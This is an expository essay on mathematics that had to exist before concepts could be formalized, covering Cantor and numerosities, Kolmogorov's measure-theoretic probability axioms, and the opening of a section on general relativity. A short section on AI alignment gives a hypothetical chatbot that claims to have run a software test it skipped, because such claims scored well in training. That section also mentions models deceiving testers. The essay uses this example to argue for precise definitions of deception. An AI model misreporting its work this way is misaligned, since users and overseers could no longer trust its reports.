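# Mathematics that had to exist before a vague concept could be formalized

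## What it means for a concept to wait on mathematics

To formalize a vague concept is to replace it with a mathematical definition from which people can prove or calculate results. The formal theories of probability, gravitation and information all drew on mathematics that other people had developed earlier for other purposes. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of probability (1933) use measure theory, a general theory of size. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation (1915) uses tensor calculus, which works on curved spaces. Claude Shannon's theory of information (1948) builds on work by the engineers Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. Earlier mathematics that a later theory uses in this way is its enabling mathematics. One might conclude from these cases that some concepts have to wait for their mathematics, meaning that nobody could have formalized them sooner. If that is true, people who struggle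 to define a concept today may need to look for new mathematics. Otherwise, they may do better to think harder with the mathematics they have.

The theory of computation provides an example of formalization. Mathematicians used to speak of an "effective method", roughly a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing proposed replacing this notion with computability by a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time, and Alonzo Church proposed other formal replacements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis allows mathematicians to replace informal claims about effective methods with formal ones. That replacement gave them a way to prove that some problems have no effective method.

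The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out his account in detail. For Carnap, explication starts informally, with examples that show which use of the vague concept is meant. The replacement should then be more exact than the original, similar enough to serve the same purposes, fruitful (it should lead to laws or theorems) and, once it meets those demands, as simple as possible. All four are matters of degree, and similarity can give way to the others. For example, zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because the change helped biology. Carnap thought that one vague concept could have several explications and that none was the correct one.

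Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a vague concept with an exact one is merely "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many traditional problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once stated precisely. That may be true of some problems, but Strawson's objection still applies wherever people keep the old word for the new definition. A theorem about the new concept applies to the original only as far as the two agree. No theorem can show how far they agree, because the original concept is not mathematical.

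### Three jobs, and a rival explanation

A formalization may need a mathematical tool for any of three purposes. The first is to state the definition, when it refers to objects or operations that earlier mathematics could not describe. The second is to prove that the defined object exists, since a description can be clear even when nothing fits it. The phrase "the largest whole number" is clear, for example, but there is no such number. The third is to make calculation possible. The chance of a given hand at cards is a ratio of two counts, which is easy to define but impractical to find by listing every deal. A theory may need a tool for one of these purposes and not the others, so saying only that it "needed the mathematics" is too coarse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics* covers a wider range of contributions, including reasoning, the discovery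 of theories and explanation, and recommends that philosophers take the subject piecemeal, which seems right here too.

For any theory that came late, the mathematics may already have been available, and people may instead have lacked a modelling decision about what to count as the concept and what to ignore. That decision can't be derived from a theorem.

In 1950, Carnap had the mathematics needed to distinguish two senses of confirmation, but he still conflated them in parts of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, as he acknowledged in the preface to its second edition. Scientists who say that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. If P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E, then confirmation in the first sense means that P(H | E) exceeds some fixed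 threshold, and in the second that it exceeds P(H). A test result that raises the chance of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but, for any ordinary threshold, not in the first. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Some of those assumptions hold for the first sense and the rest for the second, so separating the two senses removes the paradox. This requires no mathematics beyond conditional probability.

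### Galileo's squares

A puzzle in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638) makes the rival explanation look even stronger. The puzzle is whether there are as many square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) as whole numbers. There seem to be fewer, since most whole numbers are not squares, and the squares become rarer as one counts higher, falling from a tenth of the numbers up to 100 to a thousandth of those up to a million. Yet every whole number is the root of exactly one square, and every square has exactly one root, so one can pair 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, leaving nothing over on either side. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) describes the conflict in modern terms. The squares are a proper subset of the whole numbers, which suggests a smaller size, but they are also in one-to-one correspondence with them, which suggests an equal size. Galileo concluded that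 "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities.

About 240 years later, in a paper of 1878, Georg Cantor took the pairing as the test of equal size, giving two collections the same "power" when one can pair off their members completely. His 1895 *Beiträge zur Begründung der transfiniten Mengenlehre*, available in English on the mathematics wiki nLab, instead defines the cardinal number of a collection as what remains when one disregards the nature and order of its members. The modelling decision is now the choice of what to disregard. From this definition Cantor derives as a theorem that two collections have the same cardinal number exactly when one can pair off their members.

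Cantor knew that his definition of number left out one sense in which a collection can be larger than another. In a passage from the late 1880s, quoted in Mancosu's *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (2009), he grants that the whole numbers are "richer" than the even numbers and contain more "reality", but insists that their cardinal numbers are equal. One idea about size is that a collection is larger than any of its proper parts, and another is that two collections are equal if their members can be paired one to one. These ideas agree for finite collections but conflict for infinite ones, and Cantor based cardinal number on the second.

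Galileo had already used this pairing, and so had Bernard Bolzano, whose *Paradoxes of the Infinite* appeared in 1851. Bolzano paired the points between 0 and 5 with the points between 0 and 12 by the rule 5y = 12x, but declined to conclude that the two intervals have equally many points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007) suggests that traditional ideas of measurement very likely still influenced him too strongly.

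Some of what Cantor used, though, may not have been available in 1638. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a set in the modern sense is an object one can operate on, like the number 3, and mathematicians began treating collections that way only in the nineteenth century, mainly through the work of Bernhard Riemann and Richard Dedekind. Branches of geometry that do without measurement also helped to loosen the tie between size and length. The pairing test, moreover, is interesting only if some infinite collections fail it, since otherwise every infinity has the same size. In late 1873 Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired with the real numbers (the points on a line), and his proof relied on a nineteenth-century principle that the line has no gaps. But his diagonal argument of 1892 uses infinite strings of two symbols and needs no theory of the line, and it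 is hard to find a step in it that Galileo lacked the technique to follow. The pairing definition therefore seems to have depended mostly on a decision to adopt it, together with the habit of treating collections as objects.

Galileo's other intuition, that the whole is greater than the part, was not enough to compare every pair of infinite collections. Thabit ibn Qurra had already argued in the ninth century that the even numbers are half of all numbers. In the seventeenth century Emmanuel Maignan, who taught mathematics in Toulouse, tried to use the part-whole principle to defend the view that infinite collections can differ in size. He could hold that the whole numbers outnumber the even ones, because the first collection contains the second. But as Mancosu points out, the principle gave no way to compare the even numbers with the odd ones, since neither collection contains the other.

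A workable theory came only in the late twentieth century, from Fred Katz in 1981 and, in another form, from Vieri Benci and colleagues from 1995 on. Benci's version, the theory of numerosities, counts each collection's members up to 0, up to 1, up to 2 and so on, and compares the resulting sequences. The even numbers (including 0) give 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …, and the odd numbers give 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The count of even numbers is larger at every even position and equal at every odd one, so whether there are more even numbers depends on which positions are decisive. To settle such questions consistently for all sequences at once, the theory uses an ultrafilter, a device of twentieth-century mathematics. For every set of positions, an ultrafilter picks either that set or its complement as decisive, but not both. The overlap of two decisive sets must also be decisive, and so must any set that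 contains a decisive one. The theory also requires that no finite set be decisive.

The choice makes no difference to Galileo's question, because up to any number from 2 onward, there are fewer squares than whole numbers. In *Galileo’s paradox and numerosities*, Błaszczyk shows that if α is the size of the collection of whole numbers, the size of the collection of squares is the integer part of √α, which is smaller. This extends Galileo's finite example, in which 10 of the first 100 numbers are squares, to the infinite collection.

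Stating the requirements on a numerosity is easier than proving that one exists or calculating with it. A proper part must always be smaller, a collection whose counts never exceed another's must not be larger, and sums and products must behave as they do for finite numbers. Mancosu reports that a numerosity meeting these requirements for all countable collections (those whose members one can number off) exists if and only if a special kind of ultrafilter, called selective, exists. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that. Calculation is harder still, because the results depend on which positions are decisive. Descartes declined to say whether an infinite number is odd or even, and the number of all whole numbers could be either. If the even positions are decisive, the even numbers outnumber the odd by one and the total is odd; if the odd positions are decisive, the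 two are equal and the total is even.

Kurt Gödel thought that Cantor's choice of the pairing test was forced. He argued that the number of objects in a collection should not change when one changes only their properties or their relations to one another, and that the pairing test follows from this. Mancosu replies that the premise assumes the conclusion, because in the theory of numerosities the size of an infinite collection does depend on how one groups it. His reply shows that Cantor's answer was not the only possible one, but not that the two theories are equally good. Cantor's became part of the foundations of mathematics, and Mancosu does not claim that numerosities will prove as fruitful. In Carnap's terms, the case for Cantor rests on fruitfulness, which is a good reason for a modelling decision but does not prove that the decision was forced.

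### The three checks

One puzzle thus led to two formalizations, one delayed mainly by the need for a decision and the other by the need for mathematics that did not yet exist. Three checks help tell such cases apart.

1. **Can the definition be written without the tool?** If it can, the tool was not necessary for stating it. The tool may still have been necessary for proving that the defined object exists, or for calculating with it. The check also has a bias towards "yes", because a definition is much easier to rewrite in older terms once someone has found it.
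2. **Did earlier attempts fail at the point the tool repairs?** Maignan's did: it broke down over collections that only partly overlap or do not overlap at all, and these are what the counting sequences and the ultrafilter handle. A match of this kind is the best evidence of real need that history can offer. It requires that somebody tried, however, and an attempt can fail for several reasons at once. There is also a risk of reading the later theory back into the earlier author, a habit Mancosu finds in much of the writing on infinity before Cantor.
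3. **How long after the tool did the theory come?** A short lag is suggestive and proves nothing alone. Tool and theory may share a cause, such as a new practical problem that drew able people to both. A long lag counts somewhat more heavily in the other direction. Pairing was available for more than two centuries before Cantor made it a definition, so the lack of it cannot have been what held the theory up.

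### Alignment, agents and deception

Some researchers in artificial intelligence want to formalize a few of their own concepts, as Turing formalized "effective method". AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system can score well while pursuing something other than what its developers intended.

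An agent is a system that people can usefully describe as acting on its beliefs to pursue goals. A chess program that gives up its queen to force checkmate fits this description, but a falling stone does not. A thermostat is a borderline case that a definition would have to include or exclude.

Roughly, an AI system deceives someone when it causes them to believe something false because the false belief serves the system's goals. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date from its training data is only mistaken. A chatbot that claims to have run a software test it skipped, because such claims earned high scores in training, looks more like a deceiver, though it is debatable whether it has goals in the sense this definition requires.

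Nobody can measure a property, or prove that a system has it, without first defining it. If one developer reports that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials, another with a different rule for what counts as deception might get 1% or 10% from the same transcripts. The problem is worse for someone who hopes to prove that a training method never produces a deceptive system, because without a definition there is no statement to prove. Strawson's objection applies here. If the definition picks out something other than the behaviour people were worried about, a system could satisfy the theorem and still mislead its users.

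## Measure theory and the axioms of probability

For about two hundred years mathematicians defined probability by counting. Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718 divided the number of equally likely cases in which an event happens by the total number of cases. A die has six cases, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the 1933 book that set out Kolmogorov's axioms, describe how De Moivre derived the rules of probability from this definition. When two events cannot both happen, no case belongs to both, so the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the share of A's cases that also belong to B. Textbooks still presented these rules as theorems in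 1900. For quantities that vary continuously, nineteenth-century authors compared lengths, areas or volumes instead of counts.

### Where counting stops

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability of any event in the first n tosses can be found by counting cases, since there are 2ⁿ of them and all are equally likely. Counting fails for the statement "the share of heads tends to one half", because no finite number of tosses determines whether it is true. The cases are infinite sequences, and dividing one infinite count by another gives no number. Bernoulli had proved something weaker, that after any one sufficiently large number of tosses the share is very probably close to one half, but this does not settle whether the share strays again later.

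Counting also fails when one learns something that had probability zero. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that two random points on a sphere lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. One can fix the first point and divide the area of the cap around it by the area of the sphere, which gives about 0.0000021. But the second point must also lie on some great circle (a circle that cuts the sphere in half) through the first. All these circles are alike, so one may as well suppose that the circle is known. It contains 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes, two of which adjoin the first point, so the probability is 2/2,160, or about 0.00093, more than four hundred times the other answer. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill posed.

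Émile Borel replied in 1909 that the calculation with areas is right and the one with arcs is wrong. A random point falls on any given great circle with probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Borel therefore considered a thin bundle of great circles through the first point. The bundle narrows to nothing at that point and is widest 90 degrees away, so most of its area is far from the point, and equal arcs do not have equal chances. This settles Bertrand's example but does not define probability given an event of probability zero in general.

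### Hilbert's request

In August 1900 David Hilbert presented 23 problems to a congress of mathematicians in Paris. The sixth was to find axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics already played a large role, above all probability and mechanics. His model was his own recent work on geometry, which treated axioms as starting points for a theory, no longer as evident truths. Krengel (2025) argues in *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"* that Hilbert got the idea of including probability from Georg Bohlmann, who taught insurance mathematics at Göttingen and whose work Hilbert cited. The evidence is circumstantial, but Krengel finds no sign that Hilbert had thought about axioms for probability before he knew of Bohlmann's work. In a 1901 article, Bohlmann took the addition and multiplication rules as axioms.

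Mathematicians had reason to want a firmer basis for probability than equally likely cases. Krengel gives an example from a textbook by Andrei Markov in which, by Markov's reasoning, learning more about an urn leaves a person unable to state a probability they could state before. The urn holds balls of four colours in unknown proportions. Markov put the probability of drawing colour 1 at one quarter, because all the colours are equally possible. But if one then learns that colour 1 is the rarest, colour 2 the next rarest and so on, he advised making no assumption about the probabilities.

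In his 1900 lecture, translated as Hilbert (1902), Hilbert asked that a good problem be difficult "yet not completely inaccessible". Henri Lebesgue had not yet announced his theory of integration. In *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his 1933 book, Kolmogorov (1950) wrote that his task would have been "rather hopeless" before Lebesgue. But Bohlmann published improved axioms in 1908 that, according to Krengel, anticipate some of Kolmogorov's. So whether anyone could have met Hilbert's request in 1900 depends on how much of probability the axioms had to cover.

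### From lengths to abstract spaces

A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of countably many disjoint sets (sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on) add up to the size of their union. This requirement, countable additivity, goes back to Borel. Before him, Giuseppe Peano and Camille Jordan had measured sets of points on a line by approximating them with finitely many intervals. That method assigns no size to the set of all fractions between 0 and 1, because any finite collection of intervals that covers them has a total length of at least 1, while no interval contains only fractions. Borel allowed infinite sequences of intervals. One can number the fractions, then cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The total length is at most ε, which can be as small as one likes, so the set has size 0. Borel came to such coverings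 through a problem about infinite series in his 1894 thesis and published his theory of measurable sets in 1898. He did not yet connect the theory with probability.

Lebesgue used this theory of size to build a new integral, which he announced in 1901. In effect, his integral groups points by a function's value and multiplies each value by the size of the set where it occurs. An expected value has the same form, since it multiplies each possible value by its probability. Kolmogorov wrote that, after Lebesgue, two analogies became apparent, one between the measure of a set and the probability of an event, the other between an integral and an expectation.

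Lebesgue's sizes were still lengths, areas and volumes. In 1913 Johann Radon replaced them with any countably additive assignment of numbers to sets in n-dimensional space, such as an uneven distribution of mass. Two years later Maurice Fréchet observed that much of Radon's reasoning does not use the geometry of the space and works for any set of objects, provided that the subsets with sizes form a suitable collection. Fréchet wanted to integrate over spaces whose points are functions. Probability theory requires such spaces whenever the outcome of a random process is a whole path through time.

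In 1930 Otton Nikodym generalized a theorem that Lebesgue and Radon had proved only for ordinary space. Let P and Q be countably additive, with P never negative, and suppose that Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0. Then there is a function f such that, for every set A in the collection, Q(A) is the integral of f over A with respect to P. If P is area and Q is mass, f is the density, or mass per unit of area. Such a density exists even in spaces where nobody can find it by dividing the mass of smaller and smaller regions by their area.

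### Axioms before Kolmogorov's

While this theory was growing, others responded to Hilbert. Shafer and Vovk describe a dissertation by Rudolf Laemmel (Zürich, 1904) that took the addition and multiplication rules as axioms. Laemmel stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and did not explain what independence means. Ugo Broggi, who wrote his dissertation under Hilbert in 1907, used only two axioms, that the certain event has probability one and that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. He wrongly believed that if probabilities add up for two events at a time, they also add up for infinitely many. The density of a set of whole numbers is a counterexample. It is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers up to n that belong to the set. The densities of two disjoint sets add up, but each single number has density 0 and the set of all whole numbers has density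 1.

Hugo Steinhaus, who pointed out Broggi's mistake in 1923, gave countably additive axioms for an infinite sequence of fair bets on red or black. He showed that the resulting theory matches Lebesgue's theory of length on the interval from 0 to 1. A number written in binary is a sequence of zeros and ones, so choosing a random point in the interval amounts to tossing a coin forever. In 1930 he extended the axioms to infinite sequences of independent draws from that interval. His axioms were still not general, because they fixed the probabilities in advance and stayed tied to length. His younger colleague Stanisław Ulam removed this restriction at a congress in 1932, where he announced axioms for a measure of total size one on any space. He also announced a proof, found with Zbigniew Łomnicki, that one can combine a sequence of such spaces into a single product space. Ulam's axioms are very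 close to Kolmogorov's, but they were axioms for measure and included no theory of conditional probability.

Kolmogorov moved towards the abstract theory in stages. In an article dated December 1926, he sought the probability that an infinite series of random quantities converges. He assumed only that probabilities add for finitely many events, and defined the probability of convergence separately, as the result of three successive limits. In an essay written a few weeks later, he sketched a general theory of measure, with probability as a special case. He later said that the essay lacked only the treatment of conditional probability and the theory of infinite products.

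### The six axioms

Kolmogorov starts with a set E of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of E, which he calls random events. If a coin is tossed twice, E contains HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is the subset containing HH and TT. His axioms, slightly reworded, are these.

1. The events form a field: if A and B are events, so are their union, their overlap and their difference.
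2. E is an event.
3. Each event A has a non-negative number P(A), its probability.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, the probability of their union is P(A) + P(B).
6. If each event in an infinite sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

The axioms do not require equally likely cases, so they hold for a bent coin just as they do for a fair one. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and tosses are independent, two tosses give two heads with probability 0.36 and two tails with probability 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52.

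When there are only finitely many events, Axiom 6 follows from the others. A shrinking sequence of events must then stop changing at some point, and since no outcome belongs to all of them, the event at which it stops is empty and has probability 0. With infinitely many events, Axiom 6 is a separate assumption, and given the other five it is equivalent to countable additivity. To see why it implies countable additivity, split an event A into disjoint pieces A₁, A₂, A₃, … and let Rₙ be what remains after removing the first n. By Axiom 5,

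P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).

The remainders shrink and no outcome stays in all of them, so P(Rₙ) tends to 0 and P(A) is the sum of the infinite series.

Kolmogorov adopted Axiom 6 as a modelling decision, in the terms of the previous section, and did not argue that it is true of the world. He wrote that any process people can observe gives only finitely many events, and that infinite collections are idealised models. He limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the axiom because researchers had found it useful in many kinds of work.

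### The share of heads

The coin tossed forever shows what Axiom 6 contributes. Events that depend on finitely many tosses form a field, and counting gives their probabilities. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, if Axiom 6 holds on a field, the probabilities extend in exactly one way to everything that can be built from its events by countable unions and intersections. The proof uses Borel's idea of covering. One covers a set of outcomes with countably many events from the field, adds up their probabilities, and takes the lowest value that such totals approach. Constantin Carathéodory's 1914 work on measure supplies the rest of the argument.

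Let A(n,k) be the event that, after n tosses, the share of heads differs from one half by less than 1/k. It depends on n tosses only. The share tends to one half if, for every k, there is some N such that A(n,k) happens for every n from N onwards. "For every" corresponds to an intersection and "there is" to a union, so the event is

L = ⋂ₖ ⋃_N ⋂ₙ≥N A(n,k).

All three operations run over whole numbers and are therefore countable, so L has a definite probability.

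To find it, let Tₙ be the number of heads minus the number of tails after n tosses, which is a sum of n terms, each +1 or −1. In the expansion of Tₙ⁴, every product in which some toss appears an odd number of times averages to zero. The remaining products each equal 1. There are n in which one toss appears four times and 3n(n − 1) in which two tosses appear twice each, so the average of Tₙ⁴ is 3n² − 2n. The event A(n,k) fails exactly when Tₙ⁴ is at least 16n⁴/k⁴. A non-negative quantity with average m reaches a level c > 0 with probability at most m/c, so A(n,k) fails with probability at most 3k⁴/(16n²).

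For k = 10 this bound is 1,875/n². Adding the bounds for all n from N onwards gives at most 1,875/(N − 1). The chance that the share of heads differs from one half by 0.1 or more at any point from toss 187,501 onwards is therefore at most 1%, and starting later makes it as small as one likes. So for each k, with probability one, the share eventually stays within 1/k of one half. The exceptions for k = 1, 2, 3, … are countably many events of probability zero, so together they have probability zero, and P(L) = 1. Borel had stated this result, now called the strong law of large numbers, in 1909.

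Without Axiom 6, one can bound the chance that the share strays between toss N and some later toss M, but not the chance that it ever strays. Axioms 1 to 5 allow P(L) to take any value from 0 to 1. Any finite run of tosses can continue either to a sequence whose share tends to one half or to one whose share does not, so probabilities about finitely many tosses do not restrict P(L).

### Expectation given what one has learned

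Kolmogorov needed Nikodym's theorem for conditional expectation. If y is the number of heads in three tosses of a fair coin and u is the result of the first toss, the expected value of y is 2 when u is heads and 1 when u is tails. The conditional expectation is therefore a function f(u). It also has a property that can be stated without division: over the cases in which the first toss is heads, y and f contribute the same amount to the overall expectation. The contribution of y is (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/8 = 1, and that of f is 2 × ½ = 1.

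Kolmogorov took this property as the general definition. Let y be any random quantity with a finite expectation, and let u be whatever one observes. For each set A of possible values of u, let Q(A) be the integral of y over the outcomes for which u lies in A. Then Q is countably additive, and Q(A) = 0 whenever u has probability zero of lying in A. These are the conditions of Nikodym's theorem, so there is a function f whose integral over A, with respect to the probabilities of u, equals Q(A) for every A. That function is the expectation of y given u. For the conditional probability of an event B, let y be 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. Each single value of u may have probability zero, as a particular great circle does, but the definition never divides by such a probability. However, f is unique only up to a set of values with probability zero.

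Kolmogorov applied this to Bertrand's sphere. If the first point is at the north pole, the second lies on a great circle u through the poles, and θ is its angle around that circle from the north pole, from −180 to 180 degrees. The conditional distribution of θ given u has density ¼|sin θ|, which is zero at the pole and greatest at the equator, as in Borel's thin bundle. The probability that the second point lies within 10 minutes of the pole is ½(1 − cos 10′), or about 0.0000021, which agrees with Bertrand's calculation from areas.

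The answer depends on which family of circles the given circle belongs to. If one learns the second point's latitude instead, and it happens to be zero, the point lies on the equator, which is also a great circle, but by symmetry the point is now equally likely to be anywhere on it. Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probability is "inadmissible" for an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. One has to specify a measurement that has the hypothesis as one of its possible results.

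### Applying the three checks

Kolmogorov's axioms of probability can be written without measure theory. Axioms 1 to 5 use only sets and the addition of two numbers, and Axiom 6 is easy to write with a sequence and a limit. Measure theory is needed to show that interesting objects satisfy Axiom 6. Kolmogorov proved the first five axioms consistent with an example that has a single outcome of probability one. This example also satisfies the sixth, but showing that a model of endless coin tosses does so requires the extension theorem. Conditional expectation depends more heavily on measure theory, because its definition contains an abstract integral and Nikodym's theorem guarantees that the defined function exists.

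Among the earlier attempts, Broggi's failed at the point measure theory repairs, since his mistake was about countable additivity. With his three limits of 1926, Kolmogorov could define the probability he wanted without the general theory, but only by making up a definition for that case. Laemmel's attempt failed for a different reason. He needed a definition of independence, which can be written down without measure theory. Two events are independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. Kolmogorov thought that independence, more than additivity, gave probability theory its distinctive character.

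Borel is the most awkward case for the view that probability could not be formalized until measure theory existed, because he had the theory but hesitated to treat probability as a measure. He had invented much of measure theory, and in 1909 he said that it could prove his strong law. He argued from limits of finite cases instead, and his proof was imperfect. Georg Faber in 1910 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914 gave rigorous proofs with measure theory. Shafer and Vovk attribute Borel's choice to philosophical doubts. He was unwilling to assume countable additivity for probability in general, and he wondered how anyone could choose a real number at random when most real numbers have no definition that singles them out.

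Kolmogorov's axioms came 32 years after Lebesgue announced his integral, 18 years after Fréchet extended it and three years after Nikodym's theorem. Which of these lags matters depends on when the necessary mathematics was complete, and Fréchet and Kolmogorov disagreed about that. Fréchet said in 1937 that everything the axioms needed had been available since 1909, when Borel brought countable additivity into probability. In his preface, Kolmogorov credited Fréchet with the last necessary step, which was to free measure and integration from geometry in 1915.

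For coin tosses and random points on a line, Fréchet's date seems right. For the axioms in their full generality, 1915 is better, although the abstract theory then had few applications. The American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained in 1917 that the known examples on general spaces were trivial. Norbert Wiener gave an important example in the early 1920s, when he used an integral developed by Percy Daniell to assign probabilities to the paths of Brownian motion, the erratic movement of a particle suspended in a fluid. Neither date applies to conditional expectation, which Kolmogorov listed among the new parts of his book and which could not have taken its general form before Nikodym's theorem. Kolmogorov began writing in November 1932, very soon after that theorem appeared but many years after the mathematics needed for the axioms was available.

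Ordinary circumstances explain part of the 18-year gap between Fréchet's extension and the book. Fréchet spent about two and a half years of the First World War at or near the front, and in a 1925 lecture he argued that mathematicians had put too much emphasis on axioms in geometry, mechanics and probability. But the axioms also required decisions that no theorem could settle. In 1922 the statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed doing without equally likely cases and instead attaching numbers to cases, with the rule that the numbers for the parts of a case add up to the number for the whole. He thought this calculus should not be called probability, because probability was only one of its interpretations. Kolmogorov took a similar view in a 1927 essay, but in 1933 he gave the name probability to the abstract theory itself. By then he had proved definitive versions of several classical limit theorems,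 and Shafer and Vovk argue that this gave him the grounds and the authority to say that the subject needed no further axioms.

### Two theories without countable additivity

Richard von Mises proposed in 1919 to define probability through frequency. His definition starts from a collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes with two properties. First, the share of each outcome tends to a limit, which is its probability. Second, the limit stays the same in any subsequence that one selects without knowing future outcomes, for example by taking only the tosses that follow three heads in a row. A gambler therefore can't gain an advantage by choosing when to bet. Von Mises's definition includes the convergence of the share of heads, which Borel had to prove.

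It was difficult to show that collectives exist. If every conceivable selection is allowed, one of them picks out exactly the heads, and the limiting frequency of heads in that subsequence is one. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist if the selections are restricted to a countable list. In 1940 Alonzo Church allowed only selections that an effective method can carry out. He relied on the theory of computation that he and Turing had founded in 1936, so here too the mathematics needed to make a definition precise came years after the definition itself.

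Jean Ville raised a different objection in 1936 and developed it in a 1939 book. A gambler may also vary the size of the bet and the outcome to bet on according to earlier results. Ville showed that a sequence can satisfy von Mises's conditions and still be vulnerable to a strategy of this kind, which he called a martingale. The conditions therefore admit some sequences that are not random in the sense von Mises intended. Several leading probabilists spoke against collectives as a foundation at a conference in Geneva in 1937, and apparently nobody defended the idea. Kolmogorov nevertheless followed von Mises in explaining how probabilities relate to experience. He wrote that if one repeats an experiment many times, one can be practically certain that an event's frequency will be close to its probability.

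Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, accepted the addition rule for finitely many events but not countable additivity as a general requirement. He debated the question with Fréchet in 1930. In a lottery where every whole number is equally likely to win, finite additivity allows each number to have probability 0 while all of them together have probability 1. Countable additivity rules this lottery out, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity. It seems odd for an axiom of probability to forbid someone to regard the tickets as equally likely. But finite additivity alone does not determine the probability of L, and so does not settle the strong law in Borel's form. Kolmogorov's defence of Axiom 6 as a useful restriction does not refute de Finetti, who was asking which beliefs are permissible, but it explains why mathematicians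 who wanted theorems about infinite sequences adopted the axiom.

### What the axioms left out

In 1931 Kolmogorov published an article on what are now called Markov processes, in which the future depends on the present state but not on how the system reached it. The article works with transition probabilities, the chances of moving from a given state at one time to a given set of states at a later time. The chance of going from x to z must equal the sum, over every intermediate state y, of the chance of going from x to y times the chance of going from y to z. The article does not assign probabilities to whole paths.

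Kolmogorov's 1933 book shows how to define a probability on the paths of a random process. Suppose that one specifies the joint probabilities of the process's values at every finite set of times, and that these specifications agree wherever they overlap. Kolmogorov proved that they determine a unique probability on the space of all paths. (Daniell had proved a closely related theorem in 1919, without probability in mind.) But the construction assigns probabilities only to events that depend on the path's values at countably many times, and continuity depends on its values at uncountably many. The event "the path is continuous" therefore has no probability in Kolmogorov's construction, although Wiener had shown ten years earlier that the paths of Brownian motion are continuous with probability one. Kolmogorov recognized this limitation, giving the example of a path that stays below a fixed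 level at all times, and recommended stating problems, where possible, so that they involve only countably many times.

Conditional probability had gaps as well. Kolmogorov's definition allows each event's conditional probability to be changed arbitrarily on a set of observations with probability zero. When there are uncountably many events, these exceptions can accumulate, and in 1948 Jean Dieudonné gave an example in which no way of choosing the values makes the conditional probabilities obey the axioms for every observation. In 1959 Paul Lévy described another problem, in which a number is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and numbers that differ by a rational number are grouped together. If one learns that the chosen number is in the group containing π/4, the formal definition still spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval. Because the group is countable, its conditional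 probability is zero, even though one has learned that the number is in it. Lévy rejected the question because no real measurement could have such a group as its result.

Mathematicians fixed most of these problems by adding conditions on the spaces involved. Boris Gnedenko and Kolmogorov in 1949, and David Blackwell in 1956, gave conditions that exclude examples like those of Dieudonné and Lévy. The most complete treatment was Joseph Doob's *Stochastic Processes* (1953). Doob constructed probability spaces on which statements about entire paths make sense, made Ville's martingales a tool of measure-theoretic probability, and gave conditions under which conditional probabilities obey the axioms.

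## Curved geometry and general relativity

Isaac Newton described gravity as a force between masses. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in November 1915, masses instead change the geometry of space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path in that geometry. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry he needed between the 1820s and 1901. Einstein began to use it in 1912 and within months wrote down equations very close to the final ones, but he rejected them and did not return to them for almost three years.

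### What Einstein had by 1912

In 1907, while writing a review of his special theory of relativity, Einstein considered the fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In a closed box that accelerates upwards through empty space, dropped objects reach the floor together, just as they do in a box at rest on the Earth. Einstein assumed that no experiment inside the box could distinguish the two situations. He later called this assumption the principle of equivalence, and it let him study gravity by working out what happens in accelerated frames of reference.

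Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, traces the steps that followed. In 1911 Einstein used the principle to predict that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. His calculation implied that the speed of light c varies with the gravitational potential Φ, the quantity whose slope gives the force of gravity, according to c = c₀(1 + Φ/c₀²). In early 1912 he built a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which c itself served as the potential. The physicist Max Abraham tried to reach a similar result with the four-dimensional vector calculus of special relativity. Einstein objected that this calculus assumes a constant c, and Abraham gave way, keeping the formula for intervals in spacetime only for events that are very close together:

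ds² = dx² + dy² + dz² − c²dt².

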